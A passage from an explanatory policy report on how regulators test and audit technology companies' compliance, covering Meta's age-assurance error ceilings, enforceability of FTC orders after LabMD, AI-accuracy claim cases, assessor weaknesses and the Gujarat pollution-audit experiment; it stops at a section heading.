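Meta must bring in an independent auditor, who can demand access to any information, staff, systems and records reasonably relevant to the settlement's terms, unless legally privileged. According to ComplexDiscovery, that access expressly includes raw data, internal documents and internal communications. Guidehouse, by contrast, got only totals for each ad. An auditor with the raw data could draw a fresh sample of users, recalculate an error rate and check whether Meta had left out inconvenient cases.

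The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of up to six attorney general offices and can raise concerns with the attorneys general. Wider evidence on outside assessors suggests that such access and reporting matter a great deal, though neither guarantees that an auditor will find violations.

Privacy rules may limit what the auditor can see. Meta generally has to delete the data it collects for an age check soon after it has the result. It can keep the result, such as "teen" or "adult", but an auditor who arrives months later may not be able to see the selfie or document behind it. Because deleting the images protects users, running live tests during the year is a better solution than trying to reconstruct old decisions.

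The auditor's work starts two months after the settlement takes effect and ends 120 days after the fifth final report, but most of Meta's duties last ten years. If the reports are yearly, Meta will have no auditor under the settlement for the last four or five years, although its methods will presumably still need annual tests. The housing settlement suggests that this gap matters, because its published evidence stopped well before Meta's obligations did.

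### Are the numbers demanding?

It's hard to tell whether the limit requires Meta to improve, because there seems to be no published figure for how often it misjudged teenagers' ages before the settlement. A 7% ceiling on errors for 13- to 15-year-olds would change nothing if the rate was already 4%, but would require a major improvement if it was 30%. The housing targets had a similar problem at first, but within a year the published results showed that Meta had needed to improve.

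New York's rules, which are roughly comparable, set limits for five age bands, from 0.1% for children of 7 and under to 15% for 17-year-olds. Narrower bands make it harder to hide a bad result in an average. Suppose a method wrongly judges 4% of 16-year-olds and 16% of 17-year-olds to be adults. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is 10%, which meets the Meta ceiling, but the 16% for 17-year-olds exceeds New York's 15% limit.

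ComplexDiscovery warns against ranking the two sets of numbers, because they exclude different cases. New York's basic standard leaves out people who refuse to provide data and checks that give no clear answer. The state also applies the same percentages with the unclear results included. This is a good idea, because a method could otherwise improve its score by giving no answer in difficult cases.

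The best argument that the ceilings are lenient is that, under the settlement, vendors are expected to achieve 3% for younger teenagers within a year, while Meta is allowed 7% at that point and 5% from the second year. Meta has enormous resources and years of information about how its users behave. It may need the extra room if its methods are less demanding for users than a face scan or an identity document, but the teenagers it misjudges lose the same protections either way.

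### Critics and defenders

David Greene of EFF objects to age assurance, however accurate it is. He argues that the settlement builds it into every product and requires Meta to collect more personal information from users of all ages, which hackers could steal and governments could demand. In October 2025, for example, the chat service Discord said that a breach at one of its vendors might have exposed identity documents that the vendor used to review age appeals from about 70,000 users.

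Stricter ceilings could make this problem worse. If Meta lowers its false positive rate by distrusting more of its estimates, it has to ask more people for documents. The deletion rules reduce the risk but can't remove it, because hackers can steal data while Meta or a vendor holds it. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the new tools for parents but told Fortune (2026) that the settlement would subject all users to "invasive age assurance".

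New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, whose state didn't join the settlement, considers it weaker than New Mexico's own approach to Meta, according to Fortune. A state that stays out can still seek tougher terms, but it can't enforce this settlement's ceilings. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, also doubts comparisons with the 1998 tobacco settlement, partly because Meta's algorithms, unlike cigarettes, keep changing. Those changes are a good reason to repeat the tests every year, as the settlement requires.

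California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, defends the deal as "real enforceable protections" that will arrive within months. A trial could have taken much longer to produce changes, especially with appeals, and the states might have lost. Calvert (2026) writes in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that settlements are compromises and rarely satisfy advocacy groups. But speed may have affected the drafting. Peter Jackson, a data lawyer quoted by ComplexDiscovery, sees signs of a "heavy, and perhaps hasty, negotiation" in the age-assurance terms.

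Meta (2026) presents the agreement as a new industry standard that builds on its earlier work for teenagers, and says it will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube do the same. This argument is partly self-interested but also plausible, since strict limits on Instagram could send teenagers to its competitors. About $5.3 billion of Meta's payments depend on competitors accepting similar duties, including age assurance and at least five years of independent audits.

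### No results before 2027

There is no public evidence yet on whether Meta can meet the ceilings in the 2026 settlement. The settlement took effect in late August, according to PPC Land (2026), and gives Meta six months to make the main product changes. The auditor was due to start only in late October, and the first ceilings apply from about August 2027.

The ceilings for Meta's own methods become stricter a year later, so two rounds of test results would show whether its accuracy had improved, as the housing reports did in 2023. But outsiders can judge that only if the states publish the error rates, the size of each sample and how the testers chose it.

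## Which testing clauses can be enforced in law, and which can be undone?

Meta's ceilings and Rite Aid's annual tests matter only if a regulator can prove in court that the company broke them. How hard that is depends on the kind of clause:

- A numerical clause sets a result that the system has to reach, such as Meta's limit on mistaking teenagers for adults.
- A process clause tells the company to do certain work, such as running a yearly test or maintaining a security program.
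- A substantiation clause forbids the company to make a claim about performance unless it holds evidence for the claim.

### What a regulator has to prove

| Clause | What the regulator must prove | What the company will probably dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | The result missed the limit when measured as the order prescribes | The sample, the exclusions and the definitions |
| Process | The company skipped a required step or did it inadequately | Whether its work was good enough |
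| Substantiation | The company made a claim without adequate evidence | What the claim meant and what evidence counts |

Judge Tjoflat (2018) explains in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* that to have a company held in contempt of a court order, the FTC needs "clear and convincing proof" that the company did what the order forbids and was able to comply. Most civil cases require only that a claim is more likely true than not.

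Because enforcement requires showing that the company could comply, a company might avoid a numerical clause by arguing that no available system meets the limit. An order can prevent this by requiring the company to switch off any system that misses the limit, which a company can nearly always do.

The burden of proof matters when a result is close. In the earlier example of a 3% ceiling and a test on 1,100 users, a company that had to prove its compliance with 95% confidence could make at most about 24 mistakes. A regulator that had to prove with the same confidence that the true rate was above 3% would need to find at least about 44. If the count falls in between, the side with the burden of proof loses. In an enforcement case that side is the regulator, so a company with a measured rate of 3.9% might not be found in breach. The drafters can prevent this by defining a breach as a measured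 rate above 3%, whatever the true rate is.

Process clauses are easy to enforce when a company skips a step entirely. If an order requires a test every year and the company has no test report for 2025, there is little to dispute. Enforcement is harder when the company did something but the regulator thinks it wasn't enough.

### Why a court threw out the LabMD order

LabMD was a medical laboratory that tested for cancer. Around 2005, somebody installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager's shared folder later contained a 1,718-page file with the personal information of 9,300 people, including many Social Security numbers. A security firm called Tiversa downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

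Unlike most companies, LabMD fought the case. It won before the FTC's administrative law judge, but the full Commission reversed that decision in 2016. The Commission ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to maintain a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. LabMD appealed, and the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the order in June 2018.

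The court didn't decide whether LabMD's poor security had broken the law. It assumed so, and held that the order was unenforceable anyway. Tjoflat imagines what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce it:

1. The FTC accuses LabMD of leaving out a safeguard, "x".
2. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need x.
3. The FTC's expert, who is equally qualified, testifies that it does.
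4. Nothing in the order tells the judge which expert is right, so the FTC can't prove a violation.

If the judge sided with the FTC anyway and told LabMD to add x, the judge would be rewriting the order during a hearing about whether LabMD had broken it. The FTC could then ask for y, and later z, until the judge was running LabMD's business on the FTC's behalf. The court also considered it unfair to punish a company for breaking a command it couldn't understand, when each violation, or each day of one, could cost $41,484 at the time.

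Some of the opinion's language could be read to make any duty to act unenforceable, including a duty to test. Tjoflat objects that the order "contains no prohibitions" and doesn't tell LabMD to stop a specific practice. But he also suggests that the FTC could have obtained an "easily enforceable" order telling LabMD to eliminate the possibility that employees could install unauthorized programs. LabMD would have had to act to obey that order too. It therefore seems better to read the opinion more narrowly, as allowing courts to enforce a duty to act if the order gives them a standard to apply.

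On that reading, "test the system every year on at least 1,000 people" should survive, while "maintain a reasonable testing program" might not. Rite Aid's 2023 order contained both specific and vague duties. A judge could easily tell whether the company had removed a photo linked to two wrong outputs, but would find it harder to decide whether a test in a mock store, with volunteers and good lighting, "materially" replicated real conditions.

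Courts outside those three states don't have to follow the ruling, and a company that settles normally gives up its right to challenge the order. If the government asks for a penalty, the company could still argue that a clause was too vague. Rite Aid might have tried this with its similarly worded 2010 order, but it settled before any court had to decide.

### How the FTC changed its orders

The FTC had used fairly standard language in its data security orders since the early 2000s, according to Andrew Smith (2020), in *New and improved FTC data security orders*. Smith, who then ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, announced that the 2019 orders were more specific. The LabMD decision was part of the reason, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FTC Touts Revisions To Its Data Security Orders*. The new orders still required a general security program, but they added particular safeguards:

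- employee training
- controls on who can access data
- monitoring for security incidents
- a system for installing software updates
- encryption.

The FTC also made the outside assessors more accountable and required a senior officer to certify compliance every year. Inside Privacy's *FTC Summarizes 2019 Changes to Data Security Orders* notes that this could create extra duties for senior leaders. If a certificate is false, the FTC has something fairly concrete to prove, even if the underlying duty is vague.

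Specific safeguards solve only part of the problem. A judge can see whether a company encrypted its data or held a training session, but experts can still disagree about whether the training was any good. Specific duties also become outdated, because an FTC order often lasts 20 years and a test that suits today's software may be useless in ten. Combining a general duty with a list of minimum steps is a sensible compromise, because the FTC can enforce the list even if a court refuses to enforce the general duty.

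### A company that makes no claim need not test

Workado sold software meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged in its complaint that independent testing on general-purpose content found the software 53% accurate. Tossing a coin would score about 50%.

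The FTC's explanation was that Workado's model could classify only academic writing effectively, although the company said it had used blog posts and Wikipedia entries in development. The model's accuracy on academic writing may have been much higher. As with face recognition, accuracy on one kind of material was a poor guide to accuracy on another.

The settlement bars Workado from advertising its detector's accuracy without "competent and reliable evidence" that the product is as accurate as claimed, according to the FTC. This clause doesn't set a minimum accuracy. Workado could sell a detector that was right 60% of the time if it advertised 60% and had the tests to prove it. If it stopped mentioning accuracy, the clause wouldn't require any tests.

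The order against IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, has the same gap. According to the FTC, the company had advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* reports that the FTC countered the accuracy claim by noting that IntelliVision's algorithms did not rank in the top 100 of those NIST had tested by December 2023. IntelliVision also said it had trained its software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of those images.

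Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that NIST's results undermined the company's claims. The scores were useful because IntelliVision had compared itself with the rest of the market and had claimed zero bias, which a test can disprove by finding any real difference between groups. A vaguer claim, such as "designed with fairness in mind", would have been much harder to disprove. The order could therefore lead a company to make weaker claims instead of better software.

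The final order bars claims about accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias unless IntelliVision "possesses and relies upon" competent support. Deciding what counts as competent could cause a dispute like the one Tjoflat imagined. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing but will probably require information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

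A company that says nothing about accuracy can still violate deception law, which also covers implied claims. The name "AI Content Detector" implies that the product works at least to some extent. Customers may also refuse to buy software from a company that won't tell them how accurate it is. But the FTC has accepted that mistakes alone don't necessarily break the law. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a policy statement that the agency proposed in July 2026. Under the proposal, a company could be deceiving consumers if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are, or if it secretly designs a system to pursue goals that users wouldn't expect.

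Rite Aid's order required the company to have evidence of a system's accuracy before deploying it, whether or not the company advertised anything. This makes the requirement much stronger than a similar evidence standard that applies only to advertising claims, because a company could avoid that standard by making no claims and still use the system.

### A hallucination rate for medical summaries

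In September 2024, Texas reached a similar settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals generative AI software to summarize patients' records for doctors and nurses. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model makes up. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

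For five years, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to measure the product's performance. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products, even if it advertises no figures. If Pieces breaks the agreement, Texas law treats the breach as initial evidence of a new violation, which the company would then have to rebut.

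The definition of "severe" matters because a narrow one could exclude most errors. For example, reviewers might disagree about whether a wrong drug dose in a summary is a severe mistake if a nurse would probably notice it.

Even with a good definition, the advertised rate would be very hard to verify. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no severe errors in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a small p, that chance falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries against patients' records and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. A regulator could find reason to doubt the claim by asking how many summaries the company had checked.

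### What breaches have cost

The largest penalties for breaking FTC orders came from privacy cases. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order, mainly by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million for violating a 2011 order. The company had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use that information to target ads.

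| Company | Year of order | When the alleged breach began | How long until an investigation or disclosure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2012 | 2012 | About 5 years | $5 billion in 2019 |
| Twitter | 2011 | 2013 | About 6 years | $150 million in 2022 |
| Rite Aid | 2010 | 2017 or earlier | At least 3 years | New order in 2023, no penalty |

The FTC opened its Facebook investigation in March 2018, after news reports that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. By then, outside assessors had been reviewing Facebook's privacy program for years. Twitter disclosed its own practice in October 2019. The government then took more than a year to settle each case, and the whole process took seven years for Facebook and nine for Twitter.

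The size of these penalties depended on counting more than one violation a day. At today's maximum, a single continuing violation would have cost Facebook at most about $135 million and Twitter about $124 million over the periods in question. Both paid more, and Facebook paid about 37 times its single-violation maximum, presumably because the government could have counted each user or each false statement as a separate violation.

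Facebook's $5 billion penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and Twitter's penalty was about 3% of its 2021 revenue. Both are substantial, but neither case was mainly about a skipped or dishonest test, so they're only a rough guide to the penalty a company would face for one.

An order can also work before anyone pays a penalty. According to Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, the FTC told Congress in 2024 that Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, had told employees to take actions that would have violated the order. "Longtime information security employees" then stepped in and added safeguards. If that account is right, the order gave staff a reason to resist an instruction, though it helped that the company still employed people who knew what the order required.

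### How an order can end early

Many FTC orders expire after 20 years. The LabMD order would have ended in July 2036, or later if the FTC had gone to court over a violation. The FTC can also change or cancel its own order under Section 5(b) of the FTC Act if the facts or the law have changed enough to require it, or if the public interest requires it.

The company can petition for a change to the order, or the FTC can propose one itself. If the FTC proposes the change, it normally has to explain it and give the company 30 days to respond. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which cancelled the Rytr settlement, cites older cases that give the agency "broad discretion" over what the public interest requires. The agency weighs the need for the change against the need to keep the order.

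A decree entered by a court is harder to undo than a regulator's own order, because a party that wants to change the decree has to persuade the judge. The FTC also can't cancel a state's settlement, such as the one between Texas and Pieces. But a regulator can usually make its own order ineffective by not enforcing it.

### Why the FTC cancelled the Rytr order

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with more than 40 tools, one of which wrote product reviews. In September 2024, the FTC complained that these reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed. According to the FTC, the commissioners voted three to two that December to approve a final order banning Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing consumer reviews.

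The ban lasted a year. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its orders and try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, the agency voted 2–0 to cancel Rytr's order, with the company's consent. Its chairman by then was Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the original order.

The FTC's main reason was that its own complaint hadn't described a violation. The complaint had accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people. The agency said that this theory had worked in at least three situations:

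- The company supplies deceptive marketing material for others to use.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The company knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The FTC concluded that Rytr fitted none of them. An honest customer could use the tool for a first draft. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any illegal use. The agency also rejected the unfairness charge, because the complaint hadn't shown that consumers were likely to suffer substantial injury or that the harm outweighed the tool's benefits. It reasoned that an order with no violation behind it doesn't protect anyone and can only hinder innovation.

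When the two dissenting commissioners first made these arguments, Laura Smith answered some of them in *The Growing AI Conundrum* (2024), written for the consumer group Truth in Advertising. She argued that people have no economic reason to buy a tool for writing their own honest reviews, and that Rytr's marketing seemed to target companies and marketers. The order also left Rytr's other services alone.

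Smith has a good point about who would pay for such a tool, and the invented details strengthen it. Someone who wants to describe a real experience with a vacuum cleaner gains little from a draft with made-up facts. The 2025 order mentions the charge that the tool ignored accuracy but doesn't explain why an honest reviewer would want invented details. Still, the complaint lacked evidence that a fake review from Rytr had reached any consumer, and the FTC could have looked for such evidence before it banned the product.

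The procedure the FTC used to cancel the Rytr order may matter more than the merits of the decision. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* points out that the decision repeats many of the arguments from the 2024 dissent. The FTC relied on the public interest, not on new facts. Its procedure gives the company a chance to object, but Rytr had no reason to. The agency was still concerned about fake reviews, and about half an hour after announcing the decision, it said it had warned ten companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews.

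Rytr's order banned a product and didn't require any tests, so its cancellation isn't direct evidence about testing clauses. The cancellation does suggest that an order is more vulnerable if it rests on a disputed theory of what the law forbids. The FTC announced its complaint against Workado in April 2025, when Ferguson was already chairman, and later made its order against the company final. DiResta describes the FTC as now enforcing less over what AI products can do while still pursuing false claims about them. In one such case, companies sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target ads based on people's conversations. According to the FTC, the service didn't listen to anyone and consisted of resold email lists.

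Substantiation clauses probably have the best political prospects at the FTC, and they are also the easiest for a company to satisfy without testing anything.

### Have other orders changed since?

Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) says it is uncommon for the FTC to cancel a settlement without a petition from the company, and calls the Rytr cancellation the agency's first action under the plan's instruction to review old orders. DiResta's August 2026 survey of the FTC's AI enforcement gives no other example of a cancelled order, though a less prominent one may exist.

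The FTC hasn't released everyone who asked. Scott Zuckerman, whose company sold the phone-monitoring app SpyFone, petitioned in June 2025 to cancel or change the order against him and the company, and the FTC refused. Wolf (2025), in *FTC Updates (December 8-12, 2025)*, dates the refusal to about two weeks before the Rytr decision, and the same two commissioners were in office for both. Zuckerman could get little help from the Action Plan because SpyFone wasn't an AI case.

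In May 2026, Twitter's owner, X Corp. (2026), tried to use the plan by petitioning the FTC to reopen the Twitter order, citing the White House's instructions on AI. The petition described the security failures behind the original order as "specific, bounded failures" of a young company. Check My Ads opposed it, pointing out that the commissioners had unanimously approved both the 2011 order and its 2022 replacement. The case therefore differs from Rytr's, where two commissioners had rejected the legal theory from the start. But the petition shows that a company can try to use a policy on AI innovation to escape a privacy and security order that predates the AI boom.

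Presidents now have more influence over such decisions because the Supreme Court ended the FTC commissioners' independence from the president in June 2026, as Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* reports. Lawyers at Wiley argue in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* that greater presidential control makes enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. A 20-year order will outlast several administrations, and any of them could cancel it. A later administration could also enforce an order that its predecessor ignored, so a company has some reason to keep testing even when the current administration seems uninterested in enforcement.

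## Who checks compliance, and do the checks find violations?

When an FTC order requires an outside check, the company usually chooses a professional firm, sometimes with the agency's approval, and pays it. The orders generally call this firm an assessor. It examines the company's program, typically every two years, and writes a report. Under some orders, including Rite Aid's 2010 order, the FTC gets only the first report unless it asks for the others.

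A court-appointed monitor answers to a judge. The company generally still pays the monitor, but it can't dismiss them for an unwelcome report, and the monitor can report violations directly to the judge, who can punish the company.

Some orders fall in between. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018), by a lawyer who used to work at the FTC, gives the example of a 2016 order against Herbalife, a multi-level marketing company. The auditor needs the FTC's advance approval for the work plan and budget. The FTC can dismiss the auditor, and disputes over the plan or budget can go to court.

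### Facebook's 2012 order

In 2012, the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it or making it public. Facebook denied wrongdoing but accepted an order. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025) recounts the order's history. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a privacy program "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks. A court threw out the LabMD order six years later because of similar wording. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which also assessed Rite Aid's security program, became Facebook's assessor.

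FTC officials expected a lot from these assessments. David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would "make sure they are actually meeting the commitments" in the privacy policies of Facebook and Google, which had accepted a similar order. Another official predicted that an audit could take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm at the center of the 2018 scandal, got its data from an app that had collected it from the people who installed the app and from their Facebook friends. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had promised to stop giving developers access to friends' data but let many keep that access, and that it was more lenient with developers who brought in a lot of revenue.

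PwC apparently did not flag the transfer. According to Gray, the public versions of the Facebook and Google assessments don't appear to address known violations of the orders. The FTC redacted these versions heavily, so the full reports may contain more. But the FTC may not have seen all the full reports, because Facebook had to submit its biennial assessments only if the FTC asked for them.

In 2011 and 2012, a Facebook employee tried and failed to persuade senior executives to use the company's contractual right to audit outside developers who were siphoning off users' data. An assessor who checked only whether the contracts included that right would have found nothing wrong.

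In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta, formerly Facebook, to pay the state $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled users about data privacy, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). That is five times the $5 billion penalty in the company's earlier settlement with the FTC.

### Companies that set their own test

Gray attributes the weak assessments to Google and Facebook's choice of a kind of review called an attestation. In an attestation, the company's management states what its privacy controls are and chooses the criteria for judging them. The assessor then looks for evidence that the company does what it stated. At worst this is circular, because the assessor certifies the program based on the company's own assertion that it is reasonable. Gray quotes a security expert who compares it to a high jump in which the athlete designs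 the bar.

Google's assessment shows how little these assessments could require. It covered seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy program, employees working on it, and procedures for dealing with risks. The assessor confirmed, for example, that Google had a public privacy policy and trained some of its employees. The same seven points applied to every Google product, from email to self-driving cars. The redacted public version doesn't mention Google's tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser, although the FTC brought a case about that tracking, which took place during the period assessed.

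Gray also found no sign that either company's assessor had traced where personal data came from and who received it, which she considers the key part of most privacy audits. At Facebook, tracing the data would have been an obvious way to notice that other companies' apps were receiving data about users' friends.

Another expert she quotes uses passwords to explain the difference between an assessment and an audit. An assessor checks whether the company has a rule requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to create an account with a weak one. At Rite Aid, an assessor could have read and approved the company's sensible written standards for watchlist photos, but anyone who looked at a few hundred of the photos would have seen that employees were ignoring the standards.

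When former FTC commissioner William Kovacic called for a review of how the agency monitors privacy orders, a spokesman replied that the commission believed its privacy audits "work". The agency's inspector general had reviewed the consumer protection bureau in 2015 and identified no problem with its oversight of these orders. But PwC appeared to concede to *The New York Times* that an assessment certifies compliance with a standard set by the company being assessed, according to *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff.

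Gray worked from redacted documents, so PwC may have tested more than the public can see. She also thinks an attestation can work if it's detailed enough, though it will then look much like an audit. The main problem is therefore who writes the criteria. A bad assessment can do harm, because a company may use it as a defense. In a 2015 case against the identity protection company LifeLock, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued in dissent that the FTC shouldn't fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it.

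### An assessor who did find problems

Facebook's next order took effect in April 2020. It required the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and gave the assessor a larger role in judging whether its privacy program worked, according to JD Supra. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that Facebook again hired its own assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti.

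Protiviti's first report on Facebook was 230 pages long and covered only six months. Protiviti concluded that "substantial additional work is required", according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, sent the report to the FTC in July 2021 and wrote that the order had led the company to make "substantial investments" in compliance.

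In May 2023, the FTC cited those findings when it proposed to tighten the order. It alleged that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy program, that some apps could still receive data from people who hadn't used them for 90 days, and that Messenger Kids, a chat service, had let children communicate with people their parents hadn't approved. The FTC wanted to bar Meta from making money from minors' data, and from releasing new products and features until an assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps.

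Meta disputes the allegations and says it has spent vast resources on an industry-leading program. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the FTC was relying on an outdated report, the first in a series, when a newer one was probably due within months. The objection is reasonable because a program in its first six months is likely to be unfinished, but it also raises the question of why the FTC took almost two years to respond.

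The two sides have since argued mostly about whether the FTC may reopen the order. A trial judge ruled in 2023 that the court had no jurisdiction over the dispute. An appeals court disagreed in May 2025 and sent the case back, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2025). In April 2026, the government was still asking the trial court to let the FTC proceed, as MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports. The order's terms still hadn't changed by then, nearly five years after Protiviti's report.

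Protiviti's report shows that an assessor can criticize the company that hired it. The broader order probably helped, and the scandal may have too, since no consulting firm would want to miss problems at Facebook after another firm already had. But the FTC's response could make frank reports rarer, because other companies can see that such a report may lead a regulator to demand harsher terms.

Gray suggests giving companies credit for finding and reporting their own violations, as US sentencing guidelines do for companies convicted of crimes. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a related approach in a 2016 data security order. The bureau assumed a thorough audit would find problems and required the company to submit the audit report together with a plan for fixing them.

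Nobody outside the FTC can tell how often assessors find violations, because the agency has usually been reluctant to say what prompted its privacy investigations. Gray recommends that it at least keep an internal record of the reasons. Counting the violations that assessors miss is even harder, because someone has to repeat their work.

### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers repeated auditors' work in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Everyone involved knew the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 to carry out, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

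The system already barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports.

In Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the researchers describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

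- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

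The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at some of them, so the researchers could compare the honesty of the two sets of reports. These are the approximate results across all the pollutants in the comparison:

| System | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Repeat readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
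| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors often seem to have made up numbers that were just good enough to pass. For one air pollutant, 73% of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors.

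Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For a common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, that would be about 43 milligrams per liter, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. But the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The explanation seems to be that the dirtiest factories cleaned up the most, often without getting below the limit, because the regulator was toughest on them. Honest reports changed factories' behavior when the factories risked a serious penalty. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were to threaten closure or cut off the factory's utilities. For readings less than 50% over the limit, the figure was below 10%.

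### What pollution audits can teach technology regulators

The experiment is the best evidence here that the way a regulator sets up an audit can determine whether the results are true. It doesn't show which part of the new system caused the improvement, because the researchers tested all the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors at factories under the old system became more accurate after a recent repeat check. These comparisons offer clues, but neither was randomized.

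Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries and that the benefits could fade after two years if the people who repeat the readings start colluding with the auditors.

How easily someone can verify an audit of a technology company depends largely on what the auditor has to measure. A false positive rate is quite like a pollution reading, because a second tester can run the same system on a fresh sample and compare the results. But two assessors could honestly disagree about whether a "comprehensive privacy program" is reasonable.

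PwC's problem at Facebook also seems to have been different from the one in Gujarat, since nobody has shown that PwC invented results. If Gray is right, PwC answered questions that were too easy, and an assessor chosen at random and paid from a central fund could have done the same. The Gujarat reforms would help most where an order already specifies what to measure.

Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms that could easily replace one another. Few firms are qualified to audit a large technology company, and an auditor may need months to learn how its systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such complicated clients. They also note that when a few large audit firms make up the market, each firm has more reputation to protect, but they think recent US history shows that this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

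### New Mexico and the safety monitor

New Mexico was the first state to take Meta to trial over harm to children. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 for each. The state then asked Judge Bryan Biedscheid to order changes to Facebook and Instagram, and the two sides argued over whether a court-ordered monitor should supervise Meta.

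A Meta compliance executive testified in May that a monitor would only slow the development of new child safety features (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*). Whether that's true depends on the monitor's powers. The FTC's 2023 proposal would have made Meta wait for an assessor's confirmation before launching anything new, which could well have delayed safety features too. A monitor who tested features after launch would take up some employees' time but wouldn't have to delay a release.

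On August 6, 2026, Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to introduce new protections, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots and better methods for estimating age. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* that the measures run for five years. They apply only in New Mexico, Meta has no deadline for introducing them, and the company said it would appeal.

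It's less clear what happened to the monitor. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) quotes Brooke Istook of the Heat Initiative, an advocacy group, who was glad that the court would supervise the reforms and that someone official would be "checking the homework", but the article doesn't mention a monitor. If there isn't one, the judge will probably have to rely on what Meta and the state tell him, and without seeing Meta's data, the state may struggle to show that an age-estimation model works badly.

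Less than three weeks after the ruling, Meta agreed to an independent auditor in its settlement with the other states. That makes its objection to a monitor look weaker, although Meta may have found it easier to accept an auditor whose terms it had negotiated than one chosen by a judge.

### Who chooses, who pays and what they can see

The outside checks on Meta can be compared with those in Gujarat:

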